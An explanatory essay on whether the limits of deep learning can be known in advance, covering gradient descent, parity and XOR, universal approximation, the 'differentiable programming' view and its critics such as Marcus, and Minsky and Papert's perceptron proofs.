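# Can the limits of deep learning be known in advance?

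## What deep learning is and what a limit on it would be

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind current language models and most systems that recognise images or speech. Its practitioners write a program with many adjustable numbers, collect examples, and let a fixed procedure change the numbers until the program's answers come close to the right ones. They do not write the rules for turning an input into an answer themselves. For more than half a century, researchers have also tried to establish what such programs will never be able to do. Some proved theorems, others extrapolated from failures they had seen, and their record is mixed. Whether anyone can know such limits in advance depends a good deal on what counts as a limit, which in turn depends on how the programs work.

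### A network and its training

A neural network is a function with parameters. Its smallest part, the neuron or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and another number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A row of units makes a layer, and a deep network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, twenty layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

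The weights and biases are the network's parameters. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field, compare them to knobs, of which a typical system then had hundreds of millions. To set them, one needs a measure of how wrong the network currently is. This is the loss, a single number computed from the network's output and the answer it should have given. The gradient then lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if one increased that parameter slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step the other way. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, write the rule for one parameter *w* as

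*w*(new) = *w* − γ × (derivative of the loss with respect to *w*),

where γ, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

One update of one neuron illustrates these steps. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.3 and a bias of 0.1. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) + 0.1 = 0.8, which is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The right answer for this example is 1. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer, or ½ × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.02. For this loss, the derivative with respect to a weight is the error (0.8 − 1 = −0.2) times that weight's input, which gives −0.4 for the first weight and −0.2 for the second. The derivative with respect to the bias equals the error, −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.54, the second from −0.3 to −0.28, and the bias from 0.1 to 0.12. The neuron now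 outputs 1.08 − 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.92, and the loss has dropped from 0.02 to 0.0032.

Training a large network repeats this step an enormous number of times, usually averaging the gradient over a few examples at once. This variant is called *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD) because a few examples give only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole training set. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative for a weight deep inside the network. If a small increase in the weight changes a hidden unit by three times as much, and a small change in that unit changes the loss by half as much, then the loss changes by one and a half times as much as the weight. Backpropagation applies this rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. After training, the trainers measure performance on a separate test set, because they want the network to give good answers to inputs it wasn't trained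 on.

Derivatives make it practical to optimize many parameters at once. Blondel and Roulet write that search without derivatives is limited to problems with fewer than about ten dimensions, whereas methods that use them can handle billions of parameters. Software now computes the derivatives automatically, so a researcher with a new idea writes only the forward computation. That computation can include loops and branches, which is why some people use the term "differentiable programming".

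### The part that training leaves alone

Gradient descent changes only the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The network's *architecture* is the set of operations it applies, their order, and where the parameters appear in them. A person usually fixes the architecture before training begins.

A unit connected to every pixel of a 200-by-200 photograph needs 40,000 weights, one for each pixel. In a convolutional layer, each unit is connected only to a small patch, say three pixels by three, and every unit uses the same nine weights. LeCun and colleagues give two reasons for this design: neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, and a pattern that can appear in one part of a picture can appear in any other. Training finds good values for the nine weights, but it cannot make that layer compare the top left corner with the bottom right, because no unit is connected to both.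 To allow that comparison, a designer has to add more layers or a different operation.

A plain feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output, takes an input of fixed size. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates at each step. Because it uses the same parameters at every step, it can accept sequences of any length, but whatever it retains of the earlier elements has to fit into the state.

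Both designs build in an assumption about the data before training starts, and either assumption may be poor for some tasks. So when a trained network fails, the cause may be its parameters or its architecture, and we can't tell which from the failure alone.

### Parity, a small function that causes trouble

Much of the argument about limits turns on one elementary function. *Parity* takes a string of bits and returns 1 if the number of ones in it is odd, and 0 if it is even. The string 10110 contains three ones, so its parity is 1. With only two bits, parity is the same thing as exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

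| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping any bit of the input flips the answer, whatever the other bits are, so someone who has seen 99 bits of a random 100-bit string can do no better than guess at random. Yet the function is trivial to program. The program keeps a single bit of memory, flips it each time it reads a 1, and outputs it at the end.

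A small network can compute XOR as well. The course notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2024) build one from three hidden ReLU units, using the fact that XOR equals OR (1 if at least one bit is 1) minus AND (1 only if both are). Two hidden units are enough. The first adds the two bits; the second adds them and subtracts one, with the ReLU turning a negative result into zero. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's. Two ones give 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, a single one gives 1 − 0 = 1, and two zeros give 0. Without the hidden layer, a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights.

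### Three kinds of limit

That last fact is an *expressivity limit*, which means that the architecture cannot compute a particular function with any setting of its parameters. No training method can overcome this limit, because the parameters it would need to find don't exist.

A *learnability limit* is a function that the architecture can compute but that training will not find with a feasible amount of data and number of steps. In 1969, for example, anyone who knew the target function could set the weights of a multilayer network by hand to compute XOR, but nobody had a broadly effective algorithm for finding such weights from examples, according to the university course notes *Breaking Through*. Gradient descent still fails to learn parity over long strings under conditions that theorists have specified.

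A *cost limit* exists when training would succeed, but only with more data, computation or money than is available. The difference between a cost limit and a learnability limit is one of degree. If the number of steps doubles with every extra bit of input, a hundred bits put the task beyond any conceivable budget, and this can reasonably be called a learnability limit. If training costs only ten times what a laboratory can pay, cheaper chips may make it affordable within a few years.

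People often invoke a famous theorem to dismiss the first kind altogether. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a single hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs as closely as one likes, provided that the layer may have as many units as it needs. This is the universal approximation theorem. Hornik and colleagues concluded that a failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, from too few hidden units, or from a target that the input does not fully determine. (In the last case the fault is not the network's, and no other learner would do better.)

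The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the network it calls for may have to be enormous. Sutherland's *Universal Approximation* (2025) gives a construction for functions of one input between 0 and 1. It approximates the curve with a staircase, using one threshold unit for each step. If the curve is never steeper than 10 and the permitted error is 0.1, a hundred units suffice. With more inputs, the staircase becomes a grid of boxes. Ten divisions along each axis make a hundred boxes for two inputs and ten billion for ten inputs. For the pixels of a photograph, the number of boxes has thousands of digits. Sutherland points out that approximating *arbitrary* continuous functions requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whichever construction is used. The functions people care about may be much easier to approximate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee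 this.

The existence of good weights does not show that training will find them. Building the staircase requires knowing the height of the curve at every step, and so already knowing the function. Training has only a sample of the function's values, and many different functions agree on that sample. Even fitting the sample can be hard. Sutherland cites a result that finding the best weights for one ReLU unit, with squared error as the loss, is NP-hard. Unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, no method can find them for every data set in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Gradient descent nevertheless does well on many data sets of practical interest, and LeCun and colleagues remark that it usually finds good weights quickly. Training can therefore work well in practice, even though the existence of good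 weights does not guarantee it and the worst case is hard. Sutherland also notes that decision trees are universal approximators, and hardly anyone concludes from this that they can learn everything.

The theorem applies only to a fixed number of inputs within a bounded region. This restriction matters for language and arithmetic, where inputs can be any length. A network that approximates a function closely inside the region may output anything outside it.

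### Four scopes

Limits also differ in how much they cover. "Deep learning cannot do X" can mean at least four things, and establishing one of them does not establish the next.

| Scope | What the sentence then means | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| One network | This network, with its present weights, fails at X | More training, or better examples |
| One family of architectures | No network built to this plan does X | A different plan |
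| Everything trained by gradient descent | Gradient descent does not arrive at X, whatever the architecture | Another way of setting the parameters |
| Every efficient learning algorithm | No method learns X in polynomial time | Only an easier version of X, or extra information about it |

Each reading also calls for different evidence. An afternoon of testing can settle a claim about one network. A claim about a family of architectures needs an argument that covers all of the infinitely many parameter settings, which testing cannot provide. A claim about gradient descent has to rest on properties of the update rule that hold for every architecture. A claim about every efficient learner normally rests on an unproved conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

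The kind of limit and its scope also constrain each other. Limits on expressivity apply to particular architectures and tend to disappear when the designer can choose another. A result in Sutherland's notes makes this precise. If an ordinary program computes some function of a string of bits in at most *T* steps, then a network of size on the order of *T*² computes it too, so some network of moderate size can do whatever a conventional program does quickly. A limit on deep learning as a whole, at least for inputs of a given length and tasks that computers can do at all, must therefore come from learnability or from the resources required.

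People can easily slide from a narrow reading of a limit to a broad one without noticing. LeCun and colleagues write that in the late 1990s most of the machine-learning community had abandoned neural networks. One common reason was the belief that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves, though much better settings exist elsewhere. This was a very broad claim about learnability, and it was wrong in practice. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start.

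Designs that do not yet exist also make success hard to predict. In their 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton expected systems for understanding language to improve as recurrent networks learned to attend selectively to one part of a text at a time. They were right about attention, but the review does not mention the transformer, which they described some years later in *Deep Learning for AI* as "the dominant architecture in many applications". In a transformer, each position in a text uses attention to gather information from the others, so the network does not need to read the text one element at a time. If someone in 2015 had proved that no architecture then in use could do some task, the proof would still be correct today, but it would not have shown whether transformers could do it. Can anyone now state a limit that will hold for architectures nobody has yet designed?

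## The claim that deep learning is a language for writing learning algorithms

Some researchers think nobody can know the limits of deep learning in advance, because they regard it as a language for writing learning algorithms. On this view, each learning algorithm is a program written in that language, and today's networks are only the programs written so far. Their failures are therefore very weak evidence about the limits of deep learning itself.

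### Where the idea came from

The comparison between networks and programs is older than the slogan. The blogger bonotake, who wrote to several of the people involved, traced it to a 2015 essay by the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah, which compared neural networks with functional programs, where a computation is built by combining functions. Olah wrote of a "differentiable functional programming language". Olah told bonotake that similar ideas were already around before him.

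David Dalrymple dropped the word "functional" in *Differentiable Programming*, a short 2016 essay for the online magazine Edge. He based his case on weight-tying, which means using one component in several places and keeping the copies identical. The nine shared weights of a convolutional layer are an example. A programmer does the same thing when she defines a function once and calls it in many places, and Dalrymple insisted that the tied component is literally a reusable function. He added that many successful architectures reused their parts in patterns that functional programmers already had names for. He expected programmers to borrow more such patterns, sketch the structure of a program and leave the details to the optimiser. Every part would have to be differentiable, but others had already built differentiable stacks and queues, and Dalrymple thought the rest was probably a matter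 of clever mathematics.

In January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a critique of deep learning with ten complaints, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor generalisation, as MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, used the idea of deep learning as a language to answer him in tweets, which Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) collected. Dietterich wrote that deep learning is "essentially a new style of programming" and that the field was still working out its reusable constructs. He listed convolution, pooling, memory units and a few others. If that list was unfinished, Marcus's complaints might not apply to constructs developed later. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, agreed with Dietterich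 and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which is training on examples that come with the right answers.

In the same week, LeCun (2018), in *Differentiable Programming*, declared the term "deep learning" dead and welcomed "differentiable programming" as its successor. He admitted that the new name was little more than a rebranding, but thought it important that people were building a new kind of software. They assembled networks of parameterised blocks and trained them from examples with some gradient-based method, increasingly using loops and conditionals that depended on the input. This amounts to a wide definition, with no mention of neurons or layers. LeCun didn't take the generality of the language as proof that it would be enough for "true" AI, and he ended the post by warning that other concepts would be needed as well.

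### Two programs from the same parts

Recurrent networks and attention look like rival inventions. Written out as programs, they use much the same operations:

```
def recurrent(xs):                  # reads the inputs in order
    state = [0, 0]
    for x in xs:
        state = relu(A @ x + C @ state + b)
    return state

def attention(xs):                  # each position draws on all the others
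    out = []
    for x in xs:
        scores  = [dot(Q @ x, K @ y) for y in xs]
        weights = exp(scores) / sum(exp(scores))
        out.append(sum(w * (V @ y) for w, y in zip(weights, xs)))
    return out
```

The capital letters and *b* are parameters, and `A @ x` is a row of weighted sums of *x*. The attention program compares position *x* with each position *y* by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products (`dot`). The exponentials and the division turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output for *x* is a mixture of all the positions in those proportions.

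One line trains both programs:

```
parameters = parameters - rate * gradient(loss, parameters)
```

A third way to route information would need a new function, but the training line would stay the same.

The recurrent program can also compute parity by applying the two-unit XOR network described earlier at each step. With *A* set to (1, 1), both rows of *C* to (1, −2) and *b* to (0, −1), the first entry of the state minus twice the second is the parity of all the bits read so far. These eight numbers work for a string of any length, whereas a plain feedforward network needs more weights for every additional bit. This construction doesn't show whether gradient descent would find them.

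### A proof that the parts fit together

*Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) turns something very like Dalrymple and LeCun's view of deep learning into mathematics. Suppose one learner turns things of type *A* into things of type *B*, and another turns *B* into *C*. The two functions are easy to join, since the output of the first can serve as the input of the second. Joining their training is harder, because training the first learner requires the *B* it should have produced, and each training example now contains only an *A* and a *C*.

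Fong and colleagues therefore define a learner as a package of four things:

- a set of possible parameters;
- a function that computes an output from the parameters and an input;
- an update rule, which takes the present parameters, an input and a target, and returns new parameters;
- a request function, which takes the same three things and returns an input that would have served better.

The back learner's request becomes the front learner's target. For example, suppose two learners each multiply their input by a single weight, 0.5 in front and 2 behind. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The input is 1 and the target is 2. The front learner outputs 0.5 and the back learner outputs 1, so the error is −1. For this loss, the request equals the back learner's input minus its weight times the error, or 0.5 − 2 × (−1) = 2.5. The front learner trains on the pair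 (1, 2.5) as it would if it were the only learner. Its error is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, and its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The back learner trains on the pair (0.5, 2), and its weight rises from 2 to 2.05. Ordinary gradient descent on the combined function gives the same two weights, and the joint output moves from 1 to 1.435.

The main theorem is that, for a broad class of loss functions, turning the parts into learners and then joining them gives the same result as joining the parts first and turning the whole into a learner. This makes the translation from functions to learners a functor, which is a translation between two systems that preserves how things combine in each. The theorem holds for every differentiable parametrised function, so designers may add parts that look nothing like neurons. It also covers weight-tying, in which a parameter is used in several places and updated using the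 sum of the changes each place calls for. In slides for a talk with the same title, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2018) call neural networks a "compositional, combinatorial language" for specifying these parametrised functions.

This is the best support for the word "language", but it supports only the grammar, because two learners can fit together perfectly without learning anything. Fong and colleagues remark that one hopes an update brings the output closer to the target, but their definition doesn't require it, and in practice it doesn't always happen.

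### Writing functions and writing learners

The phrase "a language for learning algorithms" is ambiguous. In the mathematics of Fong and colleagues, the programmer writes a function, and gradient descent supplies the update rule, always the same one. Each architecture then yields its own learning algorithm in the modest sense that it draws different conclusions from the same examples. More ambitiously, one can write a program that learns while it runs:

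```
def learner(examples, w0, rate):
    w = w0
    for x, y in examples:
        w = w - rate * (w * x - y) * x
    return w
```

The loop is gradient descent on a single weight, but *w* is now an ordinary variable. The parameters are the starting value `w0` and the learning rate. Since the loop contains only sums and products, an outer round of gradient descent can train them, a process researchers call meta-learning. Suppose each task is to multiply by some number, and the learner sees one example with *x* = 1. If the number is 3 and `w0` is 0, a rate of 0.1 moves *w* only to 0.3, while a rate of 1 moves it to 3 in one step. Over many such tasks, the outer training will therefore push the rate towards 1. The trained program can then learn a new multiplication from a single example, without any change to its parameters.

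Large language models do something similar, though no programmer wrote the inner loop. A model given a few invented words with their translations can often use them correctly in the next sentence, even though its parameters haven't changed. This is called in-context learning. Training on text has evidently produced some procedure for learning from the text the model is given.

The ability to write learning algorithms matters for the question of limits because an algorithm that runs inside a network need not use gradient descent, so it may learn functions that gradient descent cannot learn directly. But something has to find that algorithm first. Gradient descent may be unable to discover the right one, and if a programmer supplies it instead, she deserves part of the credit for the new ability.

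### The argument in steps

Neither Dietterich nor LeCun set out the language claim as a formal argument in 2018. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Deep learning consists in writing programs with adjustable parameters and setting those parameters by gradient descent.
2. Such programs can express an enormous range of computations, learning procedures included.
3. People have tried only a small part of them.
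4. When the programs people have tried fail at something, that is no evidence about the programs nobody has tried.
5. Nobody has a proof that covers the untried ones.
6. Therefore the limits of deep learning are not yet known.

Marcus and Bengio later disagreed about the definition in the opening premise, but the range of expressible computations is hardly in dispute. A network of moderate size can compute anything an ordinary program can compute quickly, and a recurrent network with unlimited memory and time can in principle carry out any computation. Even Marcus grants, in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, that one can wire up artificial neurons in many ways, some of which might directly implement logic.

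People have also explored very few of the possible architectures. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) count 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion, ways of wiring up just eight units when each possible connection is either present or absent. Testing a billion per second would take nearly six centuries. Most of these wirings are surely worthless, and many differ only in how the units are numbered, so the count shows only that nobody has checked whether good architectures remain to be found.

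The set of architectures people have tried is growing, but the set they can express has barely changed since programmers became able to put loops, branches and memory into a trainable program. Attention needs only sums, products, exponentials and a division, and somebody could have written it down in 1990. New constructs such as differentiable stacks are useful because they make some programs much shorter, but they add few computations that were out of reach before. A claim that deep learning cannot do something may therefore stop being true as people try new architectures, if it is about the architectures in use. If it is about every architecture one could write, its truth does not change over time. Much of the disagreement between Marcus and his critics comes from mistaking one kind of claim for the other.

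The set of architectures that researchers have tried also grows unevenly. According to Synced, Marcus's greatest fear in 2018 was that the field would settle into a local minimum and study one accessible class of models in ever finer detail. The generality of the language does not address that worry, because an architecture is useful only if someone writes it.

The fourth premise is too strong, because failures can be evidence about untried programs if we know why they happened. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy four-bit numbers from examples in which the last bit is always 0. Given 1111, it typically answers 1110. Adding layers or units doesn't help. The network fails because the derivative for a weight contains that weight's input as a factor, and the last input is always 0, so the weights leading out of it never change.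 Training therefore can't teach the network what a 1 in that position means. This explanation covers every network that has separate weights for each input bit and learns by gradient descent from such examples, whether or not anybody has built it. It doesn't cover a network that applies the same weights to each bit in turn, because that network can learn from 1s in the other three positions. Marcus agrees that one can patch this case in many ways, but argues that the problem is widespread.

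So we can learn from a failure about all the programs that share its cause. If nobody knows the cause, we can learn only about the program that failed and perhaps its close relatives. Failures are therefore much more informative than the language claim allows, but less informative than critics of deep learning have often assumed.

The premise that no proof covers the untried programs is false as stated, since theorists have specified conditions under which gradient descent fails to learn long parities. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that, for most tasks of interest, nobody has shown that every architecture trained by gradient descent must fail. The lack of such a proof is not evidence that any architecture can learn those tasks, and it gives no reason to think that the limits of deep learning are far away.

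### Assembly code is a general language too

Assembly code consists of the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Every program that will ever run on that processor, including the cleverest future AI, corresponds to some sequence of them. All six steps above apply to assembly code with few changes, yet hardly anyone finds the conclusion exciting. The difficulty is finding the right program. If there are 64 possible instructions, the number of programs that are 100 instructions long has 181 digits, and a random change to a program that almost works will usually break it completely.

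A defender of the language claim can reply that a network gives a search procedure derivatives for all its weights at once. Assembly code provides none, because you can't make an instruction slightly more like a jump and see whether the result improves. LeCun's definition of deep learning includes the training method, so on his account deep learning is a language with its own search procedure.

I find this reply convincing as an account of why networks succeed where random search over machine code would not.

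It also shifts the argument from what programs can express to what gradient descent can find, and generality doesn't help answer that second question. The eight numbers for parity exist, but we can't infer from their existence whether training will reach them.

People choose the architecture without a derivative to guide them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combines trained networks with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game and records the results. Marcus notes that deep learning alone plays less well. A plain recurrent network could imitate such a search in principle, but its operations are poorly suited to the task, and all the bookkeeping would have to be learned by gradient descent. AlphaGo's designers wrote the search themselves. Optimism about deep learning as a language therefore depends partly on confidence in the people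 who will use it to write learning algorithms.

### Can the claim be wrong?

On 23 December 2019 Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, in Montreal. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but differed over terminology and history. They continued their exchange in writing. *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, the organisers' page, lists a response by Bengio on 26 December, a rejoinder by Marcus titled "A research program is not a set of techniques" and a definition of deep learning by Bengio, both on 27 December, and another essay by Marcus on 1 January.

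The definition of deep learning mattered because both men wanted to add new mechanisms. In the debate, Bengio spoke of networks that could pass variables by name, as older programming languages do. Marcus welcomed this, along with Bengio's work on causal relations and modular structure, as a broadening of the available techniques, though he doubted that it would be enough. If deep learning includes any mechanism that is added to it, nobody can show that it needs help from outside, and the claim that it is sufficient can't be tested.

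Bengio's definition of deep learning, at least as Marcus retold it, was broad enough to invite the complaint. MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020) transcribes a public discussion from March 2020 in which Marcus recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Marcus's opponent in that discussion, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, had just argued against imitating the brain, and Marcus said he had now heard both extremes from the same side. Lange's own defence was a version of the language claim. He said the field had so far tried limited structures, with limited data and computing power.

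Marcus treats the research programme as the attempt to do without symbol manipulation, rather than as a set of techniques. By symbol manipulation he means operations on variables, such as *y* = *x* + 2, that hold for every value of *x*, including values not seen before. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2015 likened symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly thought light required. The programme therefore rests on a definite claim that could prove false. But Marcus also writes that most work avoids symbols for sociological reasons, not out of logical necessity. He and LeCun can both be right, because Marcus is criticising what most researchers chose to do, while LeCun's definition concerns what their tools permit.

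The rival label, "hybrid", can be applied just as broadly. Marcus counts AlphaGo, Google Search and OpenAI's robot for solving Rubik's cube as hybrids, though he admits that OpenAI did not present its robot as one. Some of the other systems on his list build logic into networks and train the result, which makes them deep learning on LeCun's definition, so both sides can claim the same successes.

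Doerig and colleagues, neuroscientists and philosophers who study neural networks as models of the brain, answer the charge of untestability by calling such networks a "computational language" for expressing falsifiable theories. Theories expressed in a language can be refuted even though the language itself cannot. The rest of their answer comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a hard core, which its members do not test, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they do. For example, when planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and looked for an unseen planet. Keeping the core is reasonable as long as the programme is *progressive*, meaning that it yields new predictions and some of them come true. If the programme is *degenerating*, meaning that it yields nothing new, its members should eventually give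 up the core too.

Doerig and colleagues take their main example from vision research. Feedforward convolutional networks matched activity in parts of the visual system but not how that activity changes over time. Researchers added recurrent connections, and the match improved. Critics objected that children don't need millions of labelled pictures, and researchers responded with networks that learn without labels and fit the brain about as well. Doerig and colleagues conclude that shortcomings guide further research rather than block it. But they also report that as networks got better at engineering tasks, their agreement with the brain's visual hierarchy declined.

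This partly answers Marcus's objection. Deep learning can fail by Lakatos's standard if its new architectures only serve to explain away earlier failures. But that can be judged only in retrospect, and when a network fails, nobody can tell from the failure alone whether it is a signpost or a roadblock. Doerig and colleagues are least persuasive where they try to settle the matter in advance. They argue that symbolic reasoning is no roadblock because universal approximation theorems guarantee that networks can implement it, but the theorems don't guarantee that training will produce such a network.

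### LeCun against language models

LeCun has since become one of the best-known sceptics about the most successful neural networks. He left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, and explained why at a conference in Paris in July 2026.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end and is instead building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves and what follows from acting in it. He was still explaining his plans for the company in an interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

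One of LeCun's arguments, reported in Kiến Thức's Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, compares the data a language model trains on with the data a child takes in through her eyes. A typical large language model trains on some 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if her eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, she has taken in roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun infers that more text and computing power will not bring a language model to human-level intelligence, because so much of what people know comes from watching and handling things.

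The comparison is suggestive, but it does not establish a limit or identify a task that a language model must fail. Bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can get out of its data, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text condenses other people's thinking. If the problem is training on text alone, developers can add other kinds of data, as many already do with images. LeCun also makes a separate argument, that errors compound as a model writes one token after another.

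Even if LeCun is right, his limit applies only to one family of networks, trained mainly to predict text. His world models are also assemblies of parameterised blocks that learn by gradient descent, so they fit the definition he gave in 2018, when he already thought that learning to predict would have to supply part of what was missing. He can call language models a dead end and still expect deep learning to do what they cannot. If AMI's models succeed, that will support his expectation, but if they fail, that will count against these particular models, and someone who holds the language claim can still propose another program.

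## Early proofs of what networks could not do: perceptrons and recurrent networks

LeCun's argument against language models does not rest on a theorem, but some earlier critics of neural networks had theorems, and we can now compare what they proved with what happened afterwards. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that a popular kind of network could not compute parity unless some of its units received the whole input. In the early 1990s, researchers in Munich and Montreal showed why gradient descent has great trouble training a recurrent network to retain information for long. Both results are still correct, although later networks can compute parity and retain information over long stretches.

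### The perceptron and its order

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It received an image on a grid of points called the retina. A layer of "association units" had permanent connections to some of these points, and training changed only the weights from these units to the output. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), a history based partly on interviews with participants, Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 retina points, 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit could have up to 40 connections to the retina.

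Rosenblatt and his colleagues also had a theorem that if some setting of the adjustable weights gives the right answer on every training example, a simple correction rule will find such a setting after finitely many corrections. Minsky doubted this at first, but once he accepted it, he began to wonder what a perceptron could not do. For a perceptron, that is a question about expressivity, because training finds suitable weights whenever they exist.

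Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied an idealised version. The course notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* give its definition: the perceptron answers 1 exactly when

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … > θ.

Here X is the set of active points on the retina, and θ is a threshold. Each φ is a partial function, which depends on some of the points and returns 0 or 1, and has a weight α. There can be any number of partial functions, and each can be arbitrarily complicated.

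The only restriction is on how many points a partial function may depend on. The *order* of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its partial functions depends on, and the order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that performs it. Without such a restriction, a single partial function could use the entire retina and compute the answer by itself. As Minsky and Papert wrote, "if we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." They were interested in whether a machine could reach a global decision by adding up many pieces of local evidence.

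### One unit and XOR

With order 1, each partial function sees a single point, and the perceptron is just a unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose that such a unit, with weights *a* and *b*, computes XOR. Its four answers then impose four conditions:

| Input | Required answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *a* > θ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *b* > θ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ θ |

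Adding the separate conditions on *a* and *b* gives *a* + *b* > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *a* + *b* > θ. This contradicts the last row, so no such weights exist.

A perceptron of order 2 can compute exclusive-or. It has an additional partial function, with weight −2, that returns 1 only when both points are active. If the weights *a* and *b* for the individual points are 1 and the threshold θ is 0.5, the total is 0 when neither point is active, 1 when only one is, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

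### Why parity needs a unit that sees everything

XOR is parity on two bits, and it has order 2. Minsky and Papert proved that parity on *n* bits has order *n*, meaning that at least one partial function must depend on every bit, however many other partial functions there are. Each association unit in the Mark 1 had 40 connections, so the machine could not compute parity on 41 or more of its 400 points.

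The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose a perceptron of order 2 computes the parity of three bits. Any partial function of two bits is a weighted sum of a constant, the bits and their product. For example, "exactly one of *x* and *y* is on" equals *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. The perceptron's total is therefore a weighted sum of single bits and products of pairs, plus a constant.

Parity doesn't depend on which bits are on, only on how many. So if we shuffle the inputs in any way, the perceptron still computes parity. Now average the totals over all possible shuffles. The average is still above the threshold whenever the answer should be 1, because every total in it is above the threshold, and it is still not above it when the answer should be 0. But the averaging has given every single bit the same weight, β₁, and every pair the same weight, β₂. If *m* bits are on, *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs are on, and the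 averaged total is

β₀ + β₁*m* + β₂*m*(*m* − 1)/2.

This is at most a quadratic in *m*. To compute parity, it must be low at *m* = 0, high at 1, low at 2 and high at 3, so it has to cross the threshold three times. A quadratic can cross a given level only twice, which rules out order 2.

The same argument works for any number of bits. A perceptron of order *k* gives a polynomial of degree at most *k*, and parity on *n* bits requires *n* crossings, so *k* must be at least *n*. The argument doesn't depend on training or on the number of units, so it limits what any perceptron of order less than *n* can express, however large it is.

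### Connected figures

Minsky and Papert also asked whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. They proved that the order required for this task grows without bound as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some partial functions would each have to depend on many hundreds of points.

A simple version of the argument applies to perceptrons whose partial functions each see only a small circle of the retina. It uses a figure with three long parallel lines. A short stroke at the left end joins the middle line to the top or bottom line, and another stroke does the same at the right end. If both strokes go to the same outer line, the other outer line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. If one stroke goes up and the other down, all three lines form one piece.

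When the lines are long enough, no partial function depends on both ends. With both strokes going up, the total should be no higher than the threshold. Moving the left stroke down has to raise the total above the threshold, and so does moving the right stroke instead. Because no partial function depends on both strokes, moving both raises the total by the sum of the two increases, and the perceptron classifies the figure as connected when it is in two pieces. These are the inequalities that ruled out XOR, with the two ends of the drawing in place of the two bits. For perceptrons of limited order, one proof, by the engineer David Huffman, constructs figures whose connectedness encodes the parity of a string of bits.

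The book also shows that a perceptron of order 4 can compute the number of pieces in a figure minus the number of holes. It counts the active points, subtracts the pairs of active neighbours and adds the two-by-two blocks of active points. If only figures without holes are allowed, the result is the number of pieces, so connectedness has an order of at most 4. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on the figures one allows as well as on the machine.

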